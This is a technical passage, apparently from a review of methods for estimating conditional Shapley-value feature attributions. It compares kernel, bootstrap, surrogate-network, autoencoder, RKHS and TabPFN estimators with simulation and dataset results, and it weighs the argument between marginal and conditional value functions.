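Miftachov and colleagues compared the two estimators on three normal features with variance 4 and correlation 0 or 0.8. One regression function was additive, $-\sin 2x_1 + \cos 2x_2 + x_3$. The other, $-\sin 2x_1 + \cos 3x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 2\cos x_1 \sin 2x_2$, included an interaction. The outcomes had normal noise with variance 1. They chose the bandwidths by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well each row's outcome can be predicted from the other rows, and gave the integration-based estimator the true densities. The table gives the MISE with 2,000 rows, averaged over 6,000 simulated datasets, with the component-based figure first in each pair. The figures are totals over a region of inputs, so only comparisons between them are informative.

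| Function and correlation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 0 | 1.83 and 1.91 | 2.13 and 2.43 | 0.66 and 0.07 |
| Additive, 0.8 | 2.24 and 2.10 | 2.22 and 2.37 | 0.87 and 0.34 |
| Interaction, 0 | 1.90 and 2.45 | 2.22 and 2.63 | 0.30 and 0.08 |
| Interaction, 0.8 | 3.27 and 2.86 | 3.00 and 3.57 | 1.05 and 0.49 |

The errors shrank roughly as the theory predicts. Doubling the data should divide the MISE by $2^{4/7}$, or about 1.49. Between 1,000 and 2,000 rows, the component-based errors fell by factors of 1.43 to 1.77. The faster declines probably come from the smaller coalitions, whose errors shrink more quickly and still matter at these sample sizes.

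For features 1 and 2, the component-based estimator was more accurate in 29 of the 32 comparisons across four sample sizes. The three exceptions all involved feature 1 with correlated features and at least 1,000 rows. Its advantage is probably larger in practice, because the competing estimator used the true densities, which would normally be unknown.

The result was reversed for feature 3, which has a straight-line effect. The integration-based estimator was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by a factor of nine in the first row of the table. Miftachov and colleagues attribute this to the bandwidth that cross-validation chose for feature 3, which spanned all the data, so every row helped to estimate the line. A second reason, from the curvature formula, is that feature 3 has no share of the curvature when the features are independent.

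With 2,000 rows, a correlation of 0.8 raised all the component-based errors. Olsen and Christensen found the opposite for separate regressions that explain a fixed model. A likely reason is that real outcomes contain noise that strong dependence doesn't reduce, whereas a fixed model's output has no noise.

### Confidence intervals from a wild bootstrap

The normal approximation could supply confidence intervals, but it ignores the smaller coalitions. Miftachov and colleagues therefore use a wild bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by randomly rescaling the residuals, the gaps between the actual outcomes and the fitted ones. It has five steps:

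1. Fit the regression for every coalition, and record each row's residual in each regression.
2. Fit every regression again with a much wider bandwidth, about eight times as wide for 1,000 rows.
3. For each row, draw a random multiplier, which is −0.62 with probability 0.72 and 1.62 with probability 0.28. Multiply the row's residuals by it, using the same multiplier for all coalitions, and add the results to the wide-bandwidth fits to create new outcomes.
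4. Refit the regressions to the new outcomes with the original bandwidths and recalculate the attributions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and use the spread of the new attributions around the wide-bandwidth ones to set the width of the interval.

The multipliers have mean 0 and variance 1, so the new outcomes are as noisy as the old ones. Sharing a multiplier across coalitions preserves the correlation between their errors, which determines how much the errors cancel in the Shapley formula. The program uses the wide-bandwidth fits as the true values. Because these are known exactly, it can calculate the structural error that refitting introduces.

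Miftachov and colleagues prove that the bootstrap distribution approaches the true distribution of the errors. They tested the intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, with two features and the explained point (−0.5, −0.5). With normal noise, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share this often:

| Rows | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% |
| 500 | 93% | 90% |
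| 2,000 | 93% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 93% |

They attribute the shortfall to structural error. Their printed formula may also contribute, because it adds the quantiles of the bootstrap errors to the estimate, whereas correcting an estimate that tends to be too high requires subtracting them. The test covers only two features and one point near the centre of the data, so it does not show how well the intervals work where rows are scarce.

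They also applied the method to 38,435 U.S. vehicle prices, using three of the 20 available features (horsepower, weight and length). The intervals were wider for unusual vehicles. A vehicle over 5,500 pounds, for example, could be a cargo van or a luxury SUV, with very different prices. They chose the bandwidths partly to make the curves smooth and easy to interpret, which may have added structural error.

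### Averages over many predictions

A feature's average importance over a whole dataset is much easier to estimate than its share of one prediction. Gnasso defines global importance by how well the known features predict the model's output. The value function is

$$V(S) = -E\bigl[(f(X) - v(S; X))^2\bigr]$$

where $v(S; X)$ is the conditional expectation at a randomly drawn input $X$. A feature's global importance is its Shapley value for $V$. It is an average over inputs, so every row contributes to it, and the estimator needs no kernel to pick out rows near one explained point. In September 2026, Gnasso proved that the estimate is approximately normal, with a standard error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A tenfold cut in the squared error then takes ten times the data, regardless of the number of features. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid in large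 samples.

To avoid overfitting, the method splits the rows into groups and estimates the dependence between features for each group from the other groups. It also corrects a bias from random sampling. If a program estimates $v(S; x)$ by averaging $B$ random draws and then squares the difference from $f(x)$, noise in the average raises the expected square by the variance of the draws divided by $B$. Gnasso instead splits the draws into two halves, averages each half, and multiplies the two averages' differences from $f(x)$. The halves have independent noise, so the product is right on average.

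The proof requires the error in the estimated dependence to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. A kernel regression on $s$ features has a typical error of order $n^{-2/(4+s)}$, which shrinks fast enough only when $s \le 3$. In the experiments, Gnasso avoids this restriction by assuming Gaussian dependence. If that assumption is wrong, the intervals centre on the wrong value, though Gnasso derives a bound on how far off it can be.

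In a test with 500 rows and five independent normal features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. The test used only 100 simulated datasets, so each percentage has a standard error of about two percentage points. Independent features are also an easy case, because there is no dependence to estimate.

For marginal attributions, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops intervals for the average absolute share and for higher powers of it. The average absolute share is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where the standard theory fails. The method replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve that approaches it as the data grow.

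### Does a second run give the same top feature?

Many programs estimate conditional expectations from random draws, so their attributions can change between runs even if the model and data stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this changes the most important feature. They used records of 392 women with eight features, a different diabetes dataset from the one Sundararajan and Najmi used, and explained the predictions of two neural networks for 79 of the women. For the conditional attributions, they used conditional inference trees, the method of Redelmeier and colleagues, with 313 training rows and 1,000 random draws. For the marginal ones, they used KernelSHAP with 100 randomly chosen rows. They ran each method five times:

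| Network | Attributions | Patients whose top feature changed in any run | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Conditional | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| FT-Transformer | Marginal | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Conditional | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Marginal | 16.5% | 9.0% |

The conditional estimates were slightly more stable, but the difference in the third column is only three patients for each network. The settings also differed, so the experiment doesn't show that conditioning itself improves stability.

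Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. A leaf of a tree fitted to 313 rows holds at most 313 rows, so a program could run the model once for each row in the leaf and average the results. This would take fewer model runs than 1,000 draws and add no sampling noise.

The top feature changes most easily when several features have similar shares. For marginal attributions on a larger credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature for one network differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The proportion of pairs with different sets of top three features fell from 49% with 100 rows per explanation to 19% with 1,600.

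Repeated runs all use the same training rows, so the variation between them shows only the noise from random draws, not the error from having too few rows, which the wild bootstrap is meant to measure. Stable results can also be wrong. On the credit data, Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with 100 cluster centres. The attributions then varied much less between runs, but they were roughly three to eight times as far from the attributions based on all the training rows. A kernel estimator that uses every coalition and a fixed set of rows gives identical attributions in every run, even if its bandwidth is far too wide.

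## Do fitted models estimate the conditional expectations better than kernels?

A kernel estimator relies on the rows near each explained point, while a fitted model also learns from distant rows. In the earlier example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, a linear regression of the model's outputs on feature 1 has exactly the right form, because $v(1) = 2.8x_1$. With 2,000 rows, its typical error at $x_1 = 3$ is about 0.04. A kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2, the best of the three compared earlier, had a random error of 0.22 there and a structural error of −0.09.

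This works only because the true relationship is a straight line. For $f = x_2^2$ at the point (0, 0), the best straight line is flat, so the regression predicts the overall mean of 1 whichever feature is known. Although the regression has no bandwidth, its linear form smooths away all the information in the known feature. Each feature then gets −0.5, but the correct shares are −0.32 for $x_1$ and −0.68 for $x_2$.

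### Sampling or regression

Fitted models can estimate $v(S)$ in two ways. A sampling method models how the unknown features depend on the known ones, draws values for the unknown ones, and averages the model's outputs on the resulting inputs. The normal and copula methods of Aas and colleagues work this way, and so do conditional inference trees. A regression method uses least squares to predict the model's output on each data row from the row's known features, without modeling the distribution of the unknown ones. The conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error, so a flexible enough regression approaches $v(S)$ as the data grow.

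The choice between sampling and regression methods resembles the one between hybrid points and observed rows. A sampling method usually only has to estimate how the features are related, while a regression method also has to estimate how the model's output changes with the known features.

Regression needs far fewer model runs, however. To explain 250 predictions with eight features and 250 draws per coalition, the sampling methods in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* can need nearly 16 million runs. A regression method needs 1,000, one for each training row. But it must fit new regressions for each new model, whereas a sampling method can reuse its fitted distribution for any model trained on the same data.

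### One network for all coalitions

Eight features require 254 separate regressions, and 14 features require 16,382. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* avoids this with a surrogate, a single neural network $g$ that estimates $v(S)$ for every coalition. Each training step takes a data row and a random coalition, and replaces the row's unknown values with −1, a number that never occurs in the data. It then adjusts the network to reduce

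$$\bigl(f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

The network smooths even though its training doesn't use distances between rows. If it is too small or stops training too early, it misses real patterns, like a kernel that is too wide, while a large network can memorise individual rows, like a kernel that is too narrow. The researchers chose the width and learning rate with the lowest squared error on held-out rows. On all four of their datasets, the widest network they tried (512 units per layer) had the lowest error, so a wider one might have done better.

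Using one model for all coalitions can also add structural bias. The comparative study includes a linear surrogate, which has a single slope for each feature. Suppose the example above has a third feature that is independent of the others and that the model ignores. The correct slope on $x_1$ is 2.8 when feature 2 is unknown, but only 2 when it is known. With unlimited data and all six incomplete coalitions weighted equally, the linear surrogate's slopes are about 2.27 for $x_1$ and 2.00 for $x_2$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the prediction is 3, it estimates $v(1,2)$ as 4.26. The resulting shares are 1.85, 1.57 and −0.42, instead of 1.6, 1.4 and 0.

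If the features were independent, each slope would be the same in every coalition and the linear surrogate would be exactly right. This fits the study's results for a linear model, where the linear surrogate was one of the two best methods with independent features, but surrogates were among the least accurate once the features were correlated.

### A variational autoencoder

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* also introduces a sampling method based on a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses inputs and reconstructs them. Its encoder $q(z \mid x)$ turns a complete input into a distribution over short codes $z$, and its decoder $p(x \mid z)$ turns a code into a distribution over inputs. A masked encoder, $r(z \mid x_S)$, produces codes from the known features alone.

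To estimate $v(S)$, the program gives the known features to the masked encoder, draws a code, decodes it into an input and runs the model on that input. It repeats this many times and averages the outputs. If $S$ contains only person A's age of 20, the codes should be typical of 20-year-olds, and the decoder should produce the cars and mileages that 20-year-olds tend to have.

Training maximises

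$$E_{q(z \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid x_S)\bigr) - \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second trains the masked encoder to match the full encoder from less information. The last keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, such as a standard normal, and $\beta$ sets how strong this penalty is.

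Code length and $\beta$ both control smoothing. Given a code, the decoder draws each feature independently, so any dependence between features must come from the code. If the code is too short or $\beta$ is too large, different inputs get similar codes and the decoder mixes up their features. The best settings varied widely. The researchers chose two-number codes with $\beta = 0.05$ for measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, and eight-number codes with $\beta = 1$ for census records.

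They compared the methods by a version of the $\text{MSE}_v$ criterion that samples coalitions with their Shapley weights, which removes the overweighting of medium-sized coalitions. Lower scores are better:

| Dataset | Marginal version | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
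| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so exact matching is possible, and its score of 0.0436 estimates the lowest that any method could achieve. The marginal version exceeds this minimum by 0.0198, the autoencoder by 0.0100 and the surrogate by 0.0005. The surrogate therefore removes about 97% of the marginal version's avoidable error, although its raw score is only 30% lower.

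The true minimum may be slightly higher. For their exact Shapley values, the researchers drew matching rows from the test set, which includes the person whose prediction they were explaining. If they scored exact matching the same way, its estimates were pulled towards that prediction.

The surrogate has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to minimise the same squared error that the test measures. Its scores were also more stable over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the autoencoder.

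### Ridge regression with a kernel

Kernels can also serve as building blocks of a fitted model. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, represent the conditional distribution of the features by a conditional mean embedding, which is an average in a space of functions. The expected output of a model from that space is then a simple product, with no need to draw samples. In its general form, the estimate is

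$$\hat v(S) = \sum_i w_i\, f(x^{(i)}), \qquad w = (K_S + n\lambda I)^{-1} k_S$$

The vector $k_S$ contains the explained point's similarity to each row on the known features, and the matrix $K_S$ contains the similarities between all pairs of rows. The estimate is a kernel ridge regression of the model's outputs on the known features. Chau and colleagues mainly use a version for models that are weighted sums of kernels, each a product of one-feature kernels. That version applies the same kind of weights to hybrid points instead of observed rows.

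The Nadaraya–Watson estimator divides each similarity by the total, so its weights are positive and sum to one, whereas ridge weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Ridge regression chooses its weights so that the fitted curve follows the model's outputs, and the penalty $\lambda$ determines how closely. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on both the kernel's width and the penalty.

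Ridge regression with a small penalty can follow the data closely even when the kernel is wide. Chau and colleagues set the width by the median distance between rows, which is about 0.95 for a standard normal feature. At that bandwidth, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator would lose almost half of the correlation in the two-feature example. Ridge regression can avoid most of this loss by giving some rows negative weights.

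The penalty also limits the influence of isolated rows. In Zhao and colleagues' example, $f = 10x_2$ and the outlier at (5, 1) gave feature 1 a share of 5 when it should have had none. The outlier's ridge weight is $1/(1 + n\lambda)$ if no other row is similar to it on feature 1. With $n\lambda = 1$, the estimate of $v(1)$ falls from 10 to 5, and feature 1's share falls to a little over 2.5. Shrinking towards zero helps here because the correct $v(1)$ is zero. If the mean output were 50, the same shrinkage would create a large error unless the program subtracted the mean first.

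Both extremes of the penalty give the equal split again. With no penalty and no repeated values, the fit reproduces every training row's output exactly, as exact matching does. With a very large penalty, every estimate between the empty and full coalitions goes to zero.

Chau and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 points with two features, where $x_2 = (x_1^2 - 10)/b$ plus standard normal noise. The model was close to $(x_1^2 - 10)/b + x_2$. For each of five values of $b$ from 1 to 100, their method scored higher than one that assumes a normal distribution.

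However, their formula for the true conditional shares is wrong. It implies $v(2) = 2x_2$, which is correct only without noise. The formula is nearly right at $b = 1$, where the curve varies far more than the noise, but at $b = 100$ the noise dominates and the correct value is about $1.02x_2$. The results for large $b$ therefore provide little evidence about accuracy. At $b = 1$, the two features are uncorrelated because the curve is symmetric, so the normal method finds almost no dependence and returns roughly marginal shares. The test shows that ridge regression can detect a dependence that the normal method misses, but it does not include the kernel estimator of Aas and colleagues.

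### A comparison of six kinds of estimator

The comparative study does include that kernel estimator. It divides the methods into six classes: the marginal version, the kernel method, methods that assume a distribution, more flexible sampling methods (conditional inference trees and an autoencoder), a separate regression for each coalition, and surrogate models that each cover all coalitions. The regressions include linear models, random forests, boosted trees and projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the features.

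The main simulations used eight normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features. Each simulation had 1,000 training rows and 250 predictions to explain. The models ranged from a linear model to one with nonlinear effects and interactions, and the researchers compared the estimated Shapley values with the true ones.

With independent features, the marginal version was among the most accurate methods, as expected. At moderate correlations, methods that correctly assumed a normal distribution usually did best, followed by the flexible sampling methods. At a correlation of 0.9, separate regressions generally did better than the flexible sampling methods, and projection pursuit did especially well. For the linear model with correlated features, the kernel method ranked in the middle. When the explained model was a projection pursuit model or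 a random forest, the kernel method generally did worse than both the methods that assumed a normal distribution and the flexible sampling methods.

The kernel method may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned most of the regressions by cross-validation but ran the kernel method with its default settings. The simulations always used eight features, so they can't show how the kernel method's ranking changes with the number of features.

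The real datasets had different numbers of features, but no true Shapley values to compare with, so the study scored the methods by $\text{MSE}_v$:

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Marginal score | Kernel score | Best score | Kernel's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 0.89 | 8.672 | 1.540 | 1.169 | 14th of 20 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.203 | 0.143 | 0.126 | joint 12th of 19 |
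| Red wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 4th of 20 |

The kernel method got its best rank on the dataset with the most features, even though matching rows become scarcer as features are added. But the datasets also differed in correlation, number of rows and type of model, so this doesn't show that more features help. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On the abalone data, the kernel method came 14th but closed 95% of the gap between the marginal version and the best method. On the other two datasets, it closed about three quarters of the gap. Nobody knows the lowest possible score for these datasets, so even the best method's estimates may be far from the true conditional expectations.

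The type of model being explained probably accounts for much of the result for red wine. The researchers used a random forest, whose output changes in steps that smooth regressions have trouble learning. Linear, additive and projection pursuit regressions scored between 0.124 and 0.146, hardly better than the marginal version. All but one of the sampling methods that account for dependence scored between 0.093 and 0.118. They run the forest itself, as does the kernel method, so they don't have to learn its steps. Only tree-based regressions beat the kernel. The researchers therefore recommend regressions that resemble the explained model.

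The surrogate network from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* did surprisingly badly on two datasets. It scored 0.170 on red wine, worse than the marginal version, and 0.085 on census data, where the marginal version scored 0.041. The researchers hadn't tuned the network on the real datasets, to save time. The scoring may also have hurt it, because the network trains equally on all coalition sizes, while this version of $\text{MSE}_v$ gives most weight to medium-sized coalitions. A redesigned network that trained equally on all coalitions scored better, at 0.130 and 0.045. But the redesigned network was also more accurate in most simulations when judged by the true shares, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

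Computing times varied widely between methods. In one simulation, explaining 250 predictions took 9 minutes with the kernel method, 37 minutes with the normal method and 100 seconds with projection pursuit. Once the projection pursuit regressions were fitted, computing all 250 explanations took less than a second. The original surrogate network took almost 14 hours, nearly all of it for training and tuning.

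### Tabular foundation models

Separate regressions are often accurate, but fitting thousands of them can take days. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN as a way to avoid the fitting. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. Given a table of examples, it predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, it takes a table of the known features and the model's outputs, and predicts the output at the explained point.

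TabPFN has no bandwidth or penalty for the user to choose. How much it smooths depends on the patterns in its synthetic training data, which determine whether it fits a bump in a small dataset or smooths it out as noise.

Olsen and Christensen repeated the hardest of the eight-feature simulations. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat the flexible sampling methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution remained ahead, but that assumption was true in this simulation. They also used the real datasets, data splits and models from the comparative study. The table compares the best earlier method with the default variant of TabPFN 2.5, run once per coalition:

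| Dataset | Best earlier method | Score and time | TabPFN score and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | Projection pursuit | 1.169, 2 minutes | 1.138, 32 seconds |
| Abalone, 8 features | Autoencoder | 1.180, 12 hours | 1.146, 70 seconds |
| Diabetes | Linear regression | 0.126, 2 seconds | 0.126, 4 minutes |
| Red wine | Random forest | 0.071, 9 hours | 0.142, 8 minutes |
| Census | Boosted trees | 0.026, 35 days | 0.029, 11 hours |

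The times are only roughly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier times are for ordinary processors. The time saved also depends on which method TabPFN is compared with. On the eight-feature abalone data, projection pursuit scored 1.185 in under four minutes, almost as good as the autoencoder's 1.180 after 12 hours. By default, TabPFN averages eight runs with slightly altered inputs, which usually improved the scores a little but took much longer.

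On red wine, TabPFN's variants scored between 0.129 and 0.145, about twice the best score and much worse than the kernel method's 0.088. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it loses, which is fair for the census data but not for red wine. Both datasets involve tree-based models with sudden steps, the kind that the comparative study had found difficult for smooth regressions.

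They also tried TabPFN as a surrogate for all coalitions. Marking the unknown features as missing worked badly, probably because entirely empty columns were rare in its training data. They got better results by adding examples with the same features missing, but they limited the table to 50,000 rows. That left about 197 rows per coalition with eight features and only about three with 14. Separate predictions for each coalition were still more accurate overall.

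### Tests with partly known answers

Zhao and colleagues used another way to test estimators on real data, choosing cases in which part of the correct answer is known. They explained boosted-tree models trained on two datasets, one of about 17,000 hourly bike-rental records and the other of census records for about 49,000 adults.

They first measured how often simpler methods create off-distribution points. They trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from hybrid points with uniformly drawn values, and counted a point as off-distribution if its score was below 0.3. The table shows the rates for four ways of filling in the unknown features:

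| Unknown features | Bike rentals | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Taken together from a random row (marginal version) | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| Fixed at one reference value each | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| Each taken from a different random row | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| Drawn uniformly | 86.6% | 90.1% |

The marginal version was the least affected, but about half the points it produced were still off-distribution. The exact rates depend on the threshold and the classifier. The classifier was trained only on uniformly drawn hybrids, which are often easy to recognise, so it may have missed subtler impossibilities in other hybrids. The rates also don't directly measure errors in the attributions.

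Two features in the bike data have a correlation of 0.99, so their conditional shares should be similar. All four simple methods and TreeSHAP gave one much more credit than the other, but a surrogate network gave them similar shares. Two columns in the census data contain the same information on different scales, so their conditional shares should be equal. The simple methods and TreeSHAP gave all the credit to one column. The surrogate credited both, but not equally, so it had not learned the relationship perfectly.

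The surrogate needed more data than the simpler methods. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of training rows and measured how far each method's attributions moved from those it gave with all the training data. The simpler methods' attributions stabilized with relatively few rows, but the surrogate's still varied substantially, especially on the census data. This distance measures how much a method's attributions change with the sample, not whether they are correct. It is zero for filling in fixed reference values, because that method doesn't use the rows.

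Finally, they added a feature of pure noise to the surrogate's data. The feature's values came from one normal distribution 99.9% of the time and from another 0.1% of the time. The feature was independent of everything else, so its correct share was always zero. Yet the surrogate gave it high importance when its value came from the rare distribution, even after training on all the rows. Only about 15 rows in the bike training data and 33 in the census data would have such values.

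Exact matching makes the same kind of error at the outlier (5, 1). The network has learned the outputs of a few unusual rows and attributes their differences from the average to the noise feature. The problem affects so few predictions that the average score can still be good. A kernel would also have trouble, because it would find almost no similar rows for a coalition of the noise feature and several others. Stronger penalties on the network could reduce the false credit, but they could also make it miss real effects that appear in only a few rows.

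## Should a different quantity be estimated instead?

Kernels, trees and neural networks all estimate the same conditional expectations, but some researchers think these are the wrong quantities to estimate. If they are right, much of the difficulty disappears, because the main alternative, marginal expectations, needs no smoothing.

### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues start from the difference between a person's real features and the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, age and driving experience go together. But the model only receives two numbers, and anyone can type in a different age and leave the experience as it is. Judea Pearl's notation for setting inputs by hand is the "do" operator. Setting some inputs this way leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so

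$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x^\ast_S)] = E[f(x^\ast_S,\, X_{\bar S})]$$

This is the marginal value function, which describes how the output depends on the numbers the model receives. If we merely learn that person A is 20, we also expect A to have little driving experience, so the change in the expected output combines the effects of both inputs. The argument requires only that the inputs cause the output, not that we know the causal relationships among the real features.

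Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake for conditional values to credit features the model ignores. They therefore object to replacing SHAP's marginal averages with better estimates of the conditional averages, as they say Aas and colleagues do.

Marginal averages are also much easier to estimate, because every row counts equally. With 1,000 randomly chosen rows, the typical error in $v(S)$ is about 3% of the standard deviation of the outputs on hybrid points, whether one or nine features are known.

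Practice has largely moved to the marginal version. According to Gnasso, recent releases of the common SHAP tools use it by default, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* describes it as dominant in recent research. But Olsen and Christensen, also writing in 2026, call the conditional version standard.

### The price of marginal values

Marginal values depend on the model's output at off-distribution points, which made up about half of the hybrid points in Zhao and colleagues' two datasets. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a case where almost every hybrid point is impossible. Suppose an analyst adds a third feature to a dataset, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. When features 1 and 2 are known, the marginal version draws $x_3$ from other rows, so it almost never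 equals the product.

An explanation can then provide very little information about the model's behaviour on real inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives an example in which two-dimensional inputs lie on a lower-dimensional set, such as a curve. If a function fits the observed predictions, one can change its values only away from the data until it has the marginal explanation in question. The explanation therefore doesn't narrow down the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

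The marginal version also splits credit between near-duplicate features according to how the model happens to use them, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the same model written two ways. This can mislead a scientist who wants to know which measurement matters.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the question. They recommend marginal values for questions about a particular model and conditional values for questions about the world that the data describe.

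Their example of the first kind is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

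The test favours the marginal version by design. For a model that is linear in the log odds, the marginal share $\beta_j(x^\ast_j - \mu_j)$ is exactly the drop in log odds from setting feature $j$ to its mean, so no other ranking can do better on this test. The test still makes sense for an applicant who can change one input at a time, though many real changes affect several inputs at once.

For the second kind of question, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model. Ranking genes by their average absolute share recovered more of the 40 with conditional values than with marginal ones. The Lasso tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, and conditional values give some credit to the omitted genes. Conditional values also credit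 genes that merely correlate with a cause, so a high share makes a gene worth testing but doesn't show that it affects the response.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal Shapley values for the Elastic Net recovered the true genes about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours, even though that calculation assumed normally distributed features and so involved no kernel. For a linear model of correlated features, changing the model may therefore be more practical than estimating conditional expectations.

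### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues are less satisfied with this division of labour. Conditional shares depend on which features the analyst chooses to include, even if the extra ones contain no new information. If feature C is an exact copy of feature B, feature A comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, instead of before B in half of them:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac23\,[v(A,B) - v(B)]$$

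For the earlier model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, adding a copy of feature 2 changes feature 1's share at (1, −1) from 3.2 to 3.33. The two copies get −1.17 each, compared with −2.2 for feature 2 alone. If B were a protected characteristic such as sex and C a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report quite different numbers for B.

Some problems remain even when the features are independent, which makes the two versions agree. Suppose the model multiplies features that all have a mean of zero. Its expected output is zero until every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the prediction. With two features at (3, 0.1), the prediction is 0.3 and each feature gets 0.15, although the first value is extreme and the second is ordinary.

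Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people can use Shapley values to decide what to do. For the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a standard normal feature, the mean output is 0, so the only feature has a Shapley value of 2 at $x = 1$. The output is already at its maximum there, but someone hoping to raise it might see the positive value and increase $x$.

Users' preferences don't settle the dispute either. In an audit with analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that they gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each unknown feature separately from its own distribution. That variant ignores even the dependence among the unknown features, so it creates more off-distribution points than the marginal version.

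### A bandwidth between two questions

For hybrid-point averaging, choosing a bandwidth partly means choosing between these targets, because the shares move from the conditional to the marginal ones as the bandwidth grows. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, −1), a bandwidth of 1 gave feature 1 a share of 2.6, which is 0.6 too low as an estimate of the conditional share and 0.6 too high as an estimate of the marginal one.

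The intermediate share is the attribution we would get if the model received the exact known values, but the unknown features came from people whose known values were only similar. Few users want to know this. Two analysts who use different bandwidths may therefore disagree because they are unknowingly estimating different quantities. Criteria such as AICc and $\text{MSE}_v$ can't resolve this disagreement, because using them already assumes that the conditional expectation is the right target.

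### Weighting the output by the density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, propose a compromise that respects both the model and the data. They want attributions to be insensitive to the model's behaviour where data are rare. To make this precise, they compare two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, on data with density $p$. If

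$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$$

at every input, then the two values of $v(S)$ should differ by at most $T\varepsilon$, for some fixed number $T$.

Baseline Shapley values fail this test, and Yeh and colleagues prove that conditional values fail it too. For example, suppose the two features are independent standard normals, the model is $f_1 = x_1$, and the explained point is (0, 4). A second model, $f_2$, equals $f_1$ except that it adds 10 when $x_2$ is exactly 4. The density there is at most about 0.00005, so the change is only about 0.0005 under the criterion. But the expected output given $x_2 = 4$ rises from 0 to 10, because this expectation doesn't depend on how rare $x_2 = 4$ is.

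However, the criterion is very demanding. In this example, the prediction at the explained point also rises from 0 to 10 because of feature 2, so feature 2's conditional share should change. Any value function that assigns the prediction to the full coalition fails the criterion.

Their solution gives up this property. With a baseline input $x'$, such as the average of the data, the value function is

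$$v(S) = f(x^\ast_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x^\ast_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

This value function is the model's output at one hybrid point multiplied by the density there, so a very unlikely hybrid point contributes almost nothing. Yeh and colleagues call it Joint Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only value function that satisfies their criterion and six other axioms, which extend properties such as linearity and symmetry to the density.

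The shares add up to $f(x^\ast)p(x^\ast) - f(x')p(x')$, so they explain why the output times the density differs from its value at the baseline, not the prediction alone. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for every input and has two independent standard normal features, with the density scaled to 1 at the baseline (0, 0). At (2, 0), feature 1 gets a share of −0.86 only because it makes the input unusual. Adding a constant to a model's output would change the shares for the same reason.

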